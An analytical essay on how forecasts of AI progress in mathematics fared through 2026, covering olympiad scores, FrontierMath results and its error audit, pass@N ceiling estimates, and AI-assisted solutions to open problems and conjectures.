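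The USAMO came first, in March. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 95.24% on MathArena's test, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 47%, according to the training company Enterprise DNA. A year earlier, *Proof or Bluff?* had reported a best score of about 25%. GPT-5.4's score equals 40 out of 42 points, so it lost at most two points on any problem, including P3 and P6.

Human experts graded the 2025 proofs, but in 2026 MathArena used a jury of three frontier models. Such juries warrant some caution on hard problems. Moshkov and colleagues entered a system from the chip company NVIDIA in the 2026 IMO, and their model-based graders gave it about 32 points, while the official human graders gave it 30. The whole difference came from P3 and P6, where the models gave more credit than the human graders, who awarded each proof one point.

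The same entry shows why Burnham distrusted medals. It got full marks on P1, P2, P4 and P5, for 28 points, and one point each on the two hard problems, P3 and P6. The gold cutoff was 29, so without those two extra points it would have received a silver.

Other systems solved all six problems. Richard Chen reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026) that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, had scored 42 out of 42. RedNote said that no LLM had previously achieved a perfect score under the IMO's official judging. The Standard reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* that Huawei had also announced a perfect score for its model. Seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate test in which Claude Fable 5 completed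 all six problems under a standard that gave no credit for a proof missing an essential step.

In a footnote to the preview, Burnham said it would be "immensely surprising" if an off-the-shelf LLM matched AlphaProof by writing formal proofs. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports that a system built around GPT-5.6, a general-purpose model, solved formalised versions of all six 2026 problems. The system runs the model through repeated sessions of solving, reviewing and verifying, so it is more than the bare LLM Burnham had in mind, and the result came a year after his forecast.

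LLMs could now solve the harder problems, so half of "maybe next year" had come true. It is less clear whether they were creative, and P3 is the best problem for judging that. Only two of the six members of the US team, which finished second, got full marks on it, according to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Team Score Distribution*. In the *AutoFyn Technical Report*, none of the eighteen runs with models below the frontier solved it, whether they used AutoFyn or the providers' own coding agents.

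In P3, two players divide a stick of length 1. Liu Bang marks up to n points, then Xiang Yu marks up to n more, and the stick is cut at every mark. The players then take turns claiming pieces, with Liu Bang first. The most Liu Bang can guarantee is a total length of 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1), by marking the stick in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 : … : 2ⁿ. For n = 1, the pieces are one third and two thirds. Xiang Yu can do no better than halve the longer piece, which leaves Liu Bang with two of three equal pieces.

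In *IMO 2026 Solution Notes*, Evan Chen (2026) considers groups of pieces to prove that Liu Bang can do no better. Liu Bang's marks leave n + 1 pieces, which form 2ⁿ⁺¹ groups, counting the empty one. Each group has a total length between 0 and 1, so some two groups differ in length by at most 1/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1). Xiang Yu drops any pieces the two groups share, lays the groups side by side, and cuts so that the pieces match in pairs except for an overhang no longer than this bound. He halves the remaining pieces to make more pairs. Equal pieces cancel out when the players take turns, so Liu Bang's lead is no larger than the overhang. A separate argument shows that the powers of two guarantee a lead equal to the bound.

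The more obvious approach is for Xiang Yu to work step by step on the two longest pieces, halving one or trimming it to match the other. Chen notes that many people proposed strategies like this, and gives a stick on which they fail. Unlike P3 in 2025, then, P3 in 2026 could not be solved by doing the obvious thing. That makes it a much better test of what Burnham was looking for, though a correct proof could still be laborious. Burnham told the difference by reading the AI proofs against the organisers' guide, but he does not seem to have published such a reading for 2026.

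## FrontierMath: what was within reach and how fast scores would rise

The olympiad supplies only six new problems a year. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark, has hundreds, and most need mathematics well beyond the school syllabus. Besiroglu, Glazer and Olsson announced the benchmark in *FrontierMath* (November 2024). More than 60 mathematicians helped develop it. Their problems had to be new and unpublished, and typically take a specialist hours or days to solve.

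Each problem has a definite answer, such as a large integer or a symbolic expression, that a program can check. Reviewers tried to keep a model's chance of guessing it below 1%. Models can run Python code while they work. They get 1 point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. Their reasoning doesn't affect the score, whereas olympiad judges mark it.

None of the six models Epoch tested at launch solved more than 2% of the problems, although the best models scored over 90% on older mathematics benchmarks. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, looked at some of the research-level problems. He thought that, without an expert in the field, basically the only way to solve them in the near term was for someone like a graduate student to work on them, perhaps with an AI system and algebra software.

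Epoch later divided the benchmark into four tiers. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1–3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to ones that suit an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. Until June 2026, Tiers 1–3 had 300 problems and Tier 4 had 50. Epoch published 12 of these as samples and scored models on the remaining 290 in Tiers 1–3 and 48 in Tier 4.

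### What the scores measured

In 2025, Burnham wrote one report on xAI's Grok 4 model and another on Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The developers commissioned the reports, and Epoch kept editorial control.

Grok 4 scored 14% and 12% in two runs on Tiers 1–3 and solved one of the 48 Tier 4 problems, according to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*. It solved six problems that no model had solved before in Epoch's own runs, but Burnham still saw the same grinding style as in other models. For example, one competition problem was to find the probability that a line through two random points in a regular hexagon crosses a pair of opposite sides. The reference solution starts with a similar problem for a triangle, uses the result for a rectangle, and then builds up to the hexagon. Grok 4 instead used coordinates and worked out a quadruple integral.

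Only four of the 105 problems in three short-answer school competitions remained unsolved by any model, and Burnham expected models to solve those before long. He was more cautious about research. xAI had used far more reinforcement learning than it had for its earlier models, and the improvement was clear but incremental. Burnham concluded that building an AI system able to do a mathematician's job would require either much more scale or different methods.

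Deep Think did better, with 29% on Tiers 1–3 and 10% on Tier 4, both records when Burnham reported them in October 2025. For Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, he compared its results with ratings from the problems' authors, who had scored each Tier 1–3 problem from 1 to 5 for the background knowledge, precision and creativity it needed. Deep Think tended to do worse on problems that needed more knowledge (a correlation of −0.22) or more precision (−0.24). The correlation with creativity was −0.09, weak enough to be chance.

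This is surprising if creativity was what models lacked. Burnham thought that knowledge can stand in for creativity, since someone who has read more has less to invent. One contributor believed that a formula his problem relied on was not in the literature, until a model found it in slides he had written and forgotten. Deep Think could also avoid the intended reasoning. On a variant of one sample problem, it sometimes calculated the answer for small cases and guessed the general formula from the pattern, though Epoch designs the real problems to resist this.

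On this account, FrontierMath scores could rise a long way without models becoming more creative. Deep Think's olympiad results support this, since it failed all ten attempts at each of two 2024 problems, the snail puzzle and the functional equation that AlphaProof had laboriously solved. The ratings are weaker evidence because authors may not have agreed on what counts as creative, and even the correlations for knowledge and precision are small.

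### Counting every problem ever solved

Eight days after the Deep Think report, Burnham published Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025). The article reports how many problems at least one model had solved at least once. Guessing almost never works on FrontierMath, so a single success suggests that a model can find the right ideas. Burnham thought later models would probably solve such a problem reliably.

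The usual measure for this is pass@N, the share of problems a model solves at least once in N attempts. Some earlier experiments had found that pass@N grows with the logarithm of N, so each doubling of the attempts adds the same number of points. If that continued indefinitely, enough attempts would solve the whole benchmark. To test whether it would, Burnham did 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on Tiers 1–3. He also had 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can search the web.

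| Attempts | GPT-5 | Points gained | ChatGPT Agent | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | | 27% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 | 34% | 6.9 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 | 40% | 5.9 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 | 45% | 4.8 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 | 49% | 4.0 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 | | |

The gains shrank by about one point with each doubling. If that continued, the doubling to 64 attempts would add half a point and later doublings would add nothing, so Burnham estimated that GPT-5's score would level off below 50%. He acknowledged that it might instead keep rising very slowly without limit. That would make little practical difference, because even at a steady 1.5 points per doubling GPT-5 would need 36 more doublings to reach 100%. Burnham's view had changed little by August 2026, when he wrote in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) that experiments on longer thinking "tend to show logarithmic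 gains at best".

As a check, Burnham picked ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. It solved none of them. This makes it unlikely that GPT-5 was close to solving many more problems, but it is weaker evidence against rare successes. Burnham gave the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which GPT-5 gets right half the time. It would solve that problem about once in a thousand attempts. Even if all ten problems had been like this, the chance of seeing no solutions in the 1,000 attempts would have been more than one in three.

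Burnham then added every other run that Epoch had, for a total of 127 runs. Together they solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. The models mostly solved the same ones. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other model did, while ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems, which Burnham attributed to its web search.

To estimate where this total would level off, Burnham started from the 57% and extended the pattern in the table, which added 7 points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. He had no such pattern for the other models, so he assumed that further runs of them would add as much as further runs of ChatGPT Agent. This assumption added 6 points and brought the ceiling to 70%. He allowed another 10% for problems with errors in them, which left 20% of the benchmark out of reach.

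Only the 57% is a count. The 7 points depend on the gains continuing to shrink at the same rate, and the 6 points are a guess that Burnham made "for the sake of a bottom-line number". He also assumed that none of the gains would overlap, which probably made the ceiling too high. Other runs had already solved all but one of the 134 problems that GPT-5 solved, so many of the problems it solved in further runs would probably have been repeats too. The 10% allowance for faulty problems looked generous at the time, since Epoch had originally estimated that 7% were faulty and knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%.

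### The projection for 2026

For Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, Burnham's colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores over time of models that had the best score at release. The curve for FrontierMath reached 70% in the first half of 2026. In his study, Burnham called this forecast "believable", even though the best single run so far had scored 29%, because models had already solved 57% of the problems at least once. Training might only have to make them reliable on those.

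This 70% was a projection of a future model's score in one run, whereas the ceiling was about what the models of 2025 could solve in any number of attempts. Burnham gave no probability for the projection, so it cannot have a Brier score.

By March 2026 the projection seemed at risk of being wrong. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4. For the projection to hold, the Tiers 1–3 score had to rise another 20 percentage points by the end of June.

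On 11 May, however, Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. After people checked the problems, Epoch released a corrected version, v2, on 12 June. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported "small but critical errors" in 42% of problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 problems corrected and 5 removed in Tiers 1–3, and 12 corrected and 7 removed in Tier 4.

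Scores on the two versions are not comparable:

| Model | Original, Tiers 1–3 | Original, Tier 4 | Corrected, Tiers 1–3 | Corrected, Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Think (October 2025) | 29% | 10% | | |
| Gemini 3 Pro (by January 2026) | 38% | 19% | | |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (January 2026) | | 31% | | |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | 50% | 38% | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | | | 87% | 88% |

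GPT-5.4 Pro's corrected scores come from a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko that tracks benchmark results. The model did not change, but its score on Tiers 1–3 rose by 32 points. The two runs may have used different settings, but the repairs are the obvious explanation for most of the rise.

### What the errors did to the estimates

Burnham had allowed for errors in 10% of the problems in Tiers 1–3, but the audit found them in 43%. That error rate and the 70% ceiling in his calculation add up to more than 100%, so either the ceiling was too high or models had earned points on some faulty problems.

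Between 162 and 172 of the 290 private problems were sound, depending on how many of the corrected ones were among the public samples. Models had solved 165 problems by October 2025, so they may already have solved nearly every sound problem at least once. But some of those 165 may have been faulty problems that a model got credit for, for instance by reading an ambiguous question as its author intended. A model could also lose points it deserved because of an error. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a public sample problem with a mistake in its wording, where several models had correctly answered the question as written and got no credit.

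The errors also weaken the evidence that GPT-5 was levelling off. If a problem's answer key is wrong, a model can solve the problem and still be marked wrong on every attempt, so its results look the same as for a problem beyond its ability. Some of the flattening in Burnham's curves therefore probably came from errors in the benchmark. The ten problems he retried came from the 125 that no model had solved, and many of those were probably faulty.

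The projected score of 70% was probably never attainable on the original problems, because a perfect model would have scored between 56% and 59% if faulty problems earned no points. On the corrected problems, Claude Fable 5 had scored well above 70% by 12 June, within the projected period, and GPT-5.4 Pro's corrected score suggests that a model had already reached 70% in March.

Burnham was therefore right to take such a fast rise seriously. The curve's predicted timing deserves less credit, because Epoch had fitted the curve to scores lowered by errors in the problems. If the problems had been correct from the start, the same method would probably have given an earlier date for reaching 70%.

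### Old problems or new ones?

Burnham had also suggested how to interpret a score of 70% if a model reached it. The score would show better reliability if all the gains were on problems that some model had already solved, and "a meaningful advance in capability" if many were on problems that no model had solved.

The corrected scores are not enough to settle this for Tiers 1–3. Claude Fable 5 scored 87%, or about 248 problems, at least 83 more than all the models together had solved by October 2025. But Epoch had corrected up to 123 private problems since then, and older models might have solved many of those too if the questions had been correct. Running GPT-5 on the corrected problems would help separate the models' improvement from the effect of the corrections.

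Tier 4 results from before the audit partly answer this. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* counted nine problems that any model had ever solved, and a later grading correction raised the count to ten. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 15 in January 2026, including four that no model had solved before. At least five of the 15 had therefore not been solved by any model as of October. In March, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%, or 18 problems, only one of which no model had solved before. Much of the January increase came from newly solved problems, while the smaller increase in March came mostly from better reliability.

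OpenAI's access to the benchmark does not seem to explain the January result. The company funded FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. GPT-5.2 Pro solved five of those 28, and ten of the 20 that Epoch had withheld.

But a newly solved problem does not always show a new ability. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem by the topologist Joel Hass, Hass suggested a harder version, and the model solved that too. GPT-5.4 Pro's new solution was less impressive as reasoning. Epoch AI found that the model had apparently come across a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about, which let it skip much of the intended work. This is what Burnham meant by knowledge substituting for creativity.

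### The end of the classic benchmark

Burnham gave up on this kind of test shortly before the audit's results came out. In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (5 May 2026), he called the usual format obsolete. Benchmarks in this format use text-only questions with easily graded answers that human experts can work out in several hours. His main example was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. FrontierMath largely follows the same format, although its hardest problems take experts much longer. GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 50% still suggested that models had plenty of room to improve on FrontierMath, but the corrected scores in June supported Burnham's broader claim.

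Burnham advised dropping at least one part of the recipe. Tests could use pictures. Epoch's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the manual first used each part, and the best models got about 40% right. Tests could also take much longer, such as a series of card games in which a model has to learn as it plays. For work that is hard to grade, Burnham suggested using judges who already assess people, as when the 2025 olympiad's judges graded Google's proofs. Tests could also set tasks that no human can yet do, which Epoch was already trying with unsolved mathematics problems. Burnham considered all four kinds of test "far from saturated".

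On Epoch AI's podcast that month, Burnham argued that even a test that models ace on the day of its release is useful, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a measurement. He also pointed out that GPQA, released in late 2023, had lasted about two years despite the arrival of reasoning models.

Models still made some elementary mistakes. One of Burnham's favourite questions is how many trucks it takes to carry 80 flagstones of 75 pounds each in one trip, if each truck can carry 2000 pounds. Dividing the total weight by 2000 gives three, but each truck can hold only 26 whole stones, so it takes four. Deep Think got this wrong in 2025, and GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly did in May 2026. Burnham suspected that such slips mattered little in practice, because AI systems would be better at catching them during a larger task.

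## Research mathematics: expectations about unsolved problems and new ideas

In January 2026, Epoch began testing models on unsolved mathematics with FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark of 14 problems, each of which professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. In the announcement, the Epoch AI team wrote that AI systems would probably "soon be able to solve problems that no human has solved before". The team gave no date or probability and signed as a group, so this is the team's loose expectation, not Burnham's own forecast.

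### Checking an answer that nobody knows

Epoch chose problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy for a program, called a verifier, to check. One task is to find a polynomial of degree 23 with integer coefficients whose roots have a particular set of symmetries, the Mathieu group M23. A computer can quickly test any proposed polynomial, but no known search finds one that works. Other problems need a construction that works for every whole number. For these, the model writes an algorithm, and the verifier runs it on numbers that are too large for a search and have no known construction.

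The mathematicians who contributed the problems estimated how many people had seriously attempted each one, from 2–4 to 50–100. They also guessed how long the best-placed mathematician would need for an even chance of solving it, from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, but warned that these guesses might be no better than noise.

Each problem also has a grade for significance, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. The lowest is "Moderately Interesting", for problems at least ten years old that at least two independent teams have worked on. A "Solid Result" is one that a strong researcher would be happy to have as their typical output. A "Major Advance" would interest people across a broad area such as number theory, and a "Breakthrough" could be one of the year's best results in all of mathematics.

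This design avoids some of the trouble Epoch had with FrontierMath's Tiers 1–4. There is no answer key to contain errors, and no model can have read the solution. The problems can also be too hard for their own authors to solve. Mathematicians rate the importance of each problem before anyone has solved it, which makes it harder for them to decide afterwards that it was never important.

Epoch estimates that 10% to 40% of the benchmark's problems have no solution that a verifier could accept, because the object doesn't exist or is too large to check. In July, Epoch dropped two problems because their verifiers were faulty, including one on knots that had been its example of a Breakthrough. The benchmark also has to leave out most open problems, because they need a proof of a general statement rather than an object that a program can test.

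The Epoch team also listed in advance some reasons to discount a solution. A person might have supplied the main idea, an overlooked result might have provided most of the solution, or a company might have run an enormous conventional search. The first two came up within the year.

### The first solutions

In January, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could solve easier variants of the problems but showed little promise on the problems themselves. Sometimes they identified a problem as open and stopped trying to solve it.

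GPT-5.4 Pro solved an open FrontierMath problem in March. It was a conjecture from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, in the Moderately Interesting category, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. Brian had tried several times to prove it. The problem concerns hypergraphs, networks where one edge can join more than two points. The task was to build large hypergraphs that avoid a certain kind of partition, according to AI Beat's *When an AI Writes the Math Paper* (2026).

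Kevin Barreto and Liam Price had prompted the model, and one reader compared the result to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from people. That explanation is unlikely because Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all solved the problem at least some of the time when Epoch followed up using its standard setup.

The team had said "soon," and it took about two months. On 31 July, Epoch AI removed the problem from the benchmark for falling short of the minimum standard of notability. A likely reason is that the lowest category now required a problem to be ten years old, and this one was seven. Epoch had written, however, that it would be disappointing to downgrade a problem after someone solved it.

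More significant solutions followed that summer, so the expectation doesn't depend on Brian's problem. In late July, David Turturean, working mainly with GPT-5.6 Pro, solved a Solid Result problem from 1982. The problem was to describe the absolute Galois group of the 2-adic numbers explicitly, by generators and relations. David Roe, who proposed the problem, had thought the main difficulty was that the answer would probably be messy.

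In August, a team of people working with AI solved M23, a Major Advance problem. Litt had told Burnham in January that a "Manhattan project" would solve it. One team member said it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. Epoch first recorded the solution as human, because its rules credited AI only when the core ideas came unambiguously from AI. In September it introduced a "human + AI" label for problems that people probably would not have solved without AI, and relabelled several solutions. It suggested counting these as AI solutions when an analysis has to choose between human and AI.

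Epoch did provisionally credit AI with another August result, a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Nechita (2026), in *New Hadamard matrices*, describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the matrix in a tweet. Alpöge, two other people and Claude had found it over a weekend, along with matrices for every other missing order up to 2000.

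### Daniel Litt's forecasts

Burnham gave no probabilities for research mathematics on the January podcast, but his guest Daniel Litt did. Litt had bet Tamay Besiroglu, at 3-to-1 odds, that by early 2030 no AI system would be able to write papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal. The system would have to work autonomously and repeatably for about $100,000 a paper, roughly his estimate for a human-written one. The odds imply a 25% chance that AI would succeed. Litt told Epoch AI that this now felt "a little bit low".

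Litt also predicted that AI would not autonomously solve any of the Millennium Prize Problems within ten years. These are seven problems, six of them then unsolved, each with a $1 million prize. He expected at most one to be solved by any means in that time, and gave the Riemann hypothesis about a 15% chance.

Litt reasoned that AI wasn't helping with the main bottlenecks. The open problems it had solved by January were about as hard as easy or medium olympiad problems, and when he asked models for ideas on deep problems, their answers were almost always nonsense. He said he would be impressed by an interesting new definition, a good conjecture, the beginnings of a theory, or a technique with no precursor in the literature, but he had seen none of these from a model.

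### Burnham's question about new ideas

AI's results improved a great deal over the next seven months. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős knew an arrangement where the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any ε > 0 the number stays below n¹⁺ᵋ once n is large enough. The model showed that this bound fails for some fixed ε.

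On 19 July, Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he had found using Claude Fable 5. According to the conjecture, any polynomial map that stretches volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere has a polynomial inverse. Alpöge's map meets this condition but has no inverse of any kind.

On 1 August, OpenAI published AI solutions to ten problems that were each at least ten years old, with proofs that a computer could check. According to Slashdot, the results include the existence of non-sofic groups (a long-standing question in group theory) and a better upper bound on how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions.

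Two weeks later, Burnham published nine questions about AI for Epoch AI. The last was whether AI can come up with "new ideas". Burnham thought mathematics might be the field where AI was closest to real innovation. But from mathematicians' descriptions, he had the sense that AI's insights so far were all "the sort of things that humans can and do regularly come up with".

This is a judgment about results up to August, not a forecast. It also sets a higher standard than Burnham had used for the olympiad, where people regularly find solutions he would call creative. An AI idea could easily be creative by the 2025 standard and still be ordinary by the August 2026 standard.

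The unit distance result shows why the judgment was reasonable. The counterexample uses algebraic number theory, which seems to have little to do with points in a plane. According to Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, an expert in that subject who had set out to find a counterexample would probably have succeeded. Few people would have tried, because most mathematicians believed the conjecture. On this account, the model's advantages were wide knowledge and no fixed expectation about the answer. Epoch AI had likewise written in July that even the most impressive AI results applied known techniques.

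The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes a mathematician who saw it differently, taking the same result as proof that AI can have "original ingenious ideas". When mathematicians call an idea good, they often mean that it connects two distant subjects, so the disagreement may partly be about words.

### FrontierMath Erdős

On 1 September, Burnham and Tom Adamczewski announced a second benchmark of unsolved problems in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). AI companies had been reporting their successes without disclosing how many problems they had tried, so nobody knew the success rate.

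Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and many of those AI had solved were obscure. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, therefore chose the 68 he considered most interesting and difficult from the 652 still open. He thought AI had already solved three to five of this quality.

To solve a problem, a model must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. This allows general statements, which Epoch's verifiers cannot handle, and conjectures that turn out to be false. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can consult 476,000 mathematics papers from before 2023.

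Of the five models Epoch tested, only a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved anything, and it solved two of the 68. The other four, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, solved none. Epoch also gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and varied setups, which brought its total to five:

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
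|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 concerns sets of whole numbers in which different selections always have different sums, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that no fixed fraction works.

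Every solution to problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than $300, so the official score of 3% partly reflects the budget. Epoch spent over $220,000 on all the attempts, but most of the other 63 problems remained unsolved after two to five attempts each.

The score probably also understates what the models can do, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. The unit distance proof was 18 pages in ordinary language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because it relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet written in Lean.

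Burnham and Adamczewski concluded that AI breakthroughs were "real but still fairly uncommon". They added that AI was not yet particularly likely to solve an arbitrary problem of this kind, at least under these conditions.

### September to December 2026

One week later, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the question is whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed. About 10,000 AI agents showed in 88 hours that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

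Some mathematicians consider the outside force a loophole. The official problem allows it, but Scientific American reported that many experts have in mind a version without an outside force, and that it was unclear whether the method could work for that version. In November, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster proved that version too, with heavy use of AI, as Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026).

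On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 more results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had posed about 4,000 open problems. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions, or about 6% of the problems it tried. This success rate is not far from the 3% on FrontierMath Erdős, though the problems were different and fewer than half of OpenAI's results came with a complete Lean proof. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000.

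Next was the Riemann hypothesis, often considered the most important open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, has real part exactly 1/2. These zeros control how the prime numbers are spread out. In August, Claude raised the share of zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis to at least 67.2%. James Maynard, a Fields medallist, told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from the approaches used there to the hypothesis itself (*No, AI Didn’t Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math*). On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean and has passed several independent checks.

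On 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions by constructing spaces that match the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). Epoch had included a problem that amounts to disproving this conjecture in FrontierMath: Open Problems, since mathematicians had no consensus on whether the conjecture was true.

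Litt expected at most one Millennium problem to be solved in ten years, but that forecast failed within ten months. Whether his narrower forecast, that AI would solve none autonomously, also failed depends on how strictly one reads "autonomously". OpenAI's researchers told The New York Times that they passed key ideas between teams of agents during the Navier–Stokes work (*OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*). The Riemann proof seems to have needed Alpöge's expertise, though he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

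The bet on *Annals* papers runs until 2030, but Litt's side looks weak. Leech and colleagues judge at least three of the October results worthy of a Fields Medal, and the estimated costs are far below $100,000.

### Are there new ideas in the proofs?

Burnham does not seem to have published a response to any of these proofs. In late November, his most recent piece in *AI in math*, Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, was the announcement of FrontierMath Erdős. His judgment about AI's insights therefore predates the Navier–Stokes result, and it is unclear whether he still holds it.

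The Navier–Stokes proof fits that judgment fairly well. It uses an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Buckmaster, who built on the same work, insists that the key ideas are theirs and thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. This is close to the Epoch team's warning about solutions that rely mostly on earlier results, although the team also said that adapting known results in new ways is no reason to discount a solution, since much mathematical research consists of this.

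The Riemann proof is much harder to assess because no one can yet read it. Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Experts could not make sense of his outline of the argument either. One told Quanta Magazine, for *Transformation*, that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. The code shows that the hypothesis is true, but not whether the proof contains a profound new idea or is an enormous version of the grinding that Burnham saw in AlphaProof. If it is a grind, it would support Litt's view that this approach can settle problems mathematicians care about.

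OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis may be a better place to look. This hypothesis is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis and keeps the zeros at least some fixed distance from the line where the real part is 1. Human experts have worked through the proof, and one called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). But a proof can have important implications without containing a new kind of idea. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed, and that experts can need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaging of old ones.
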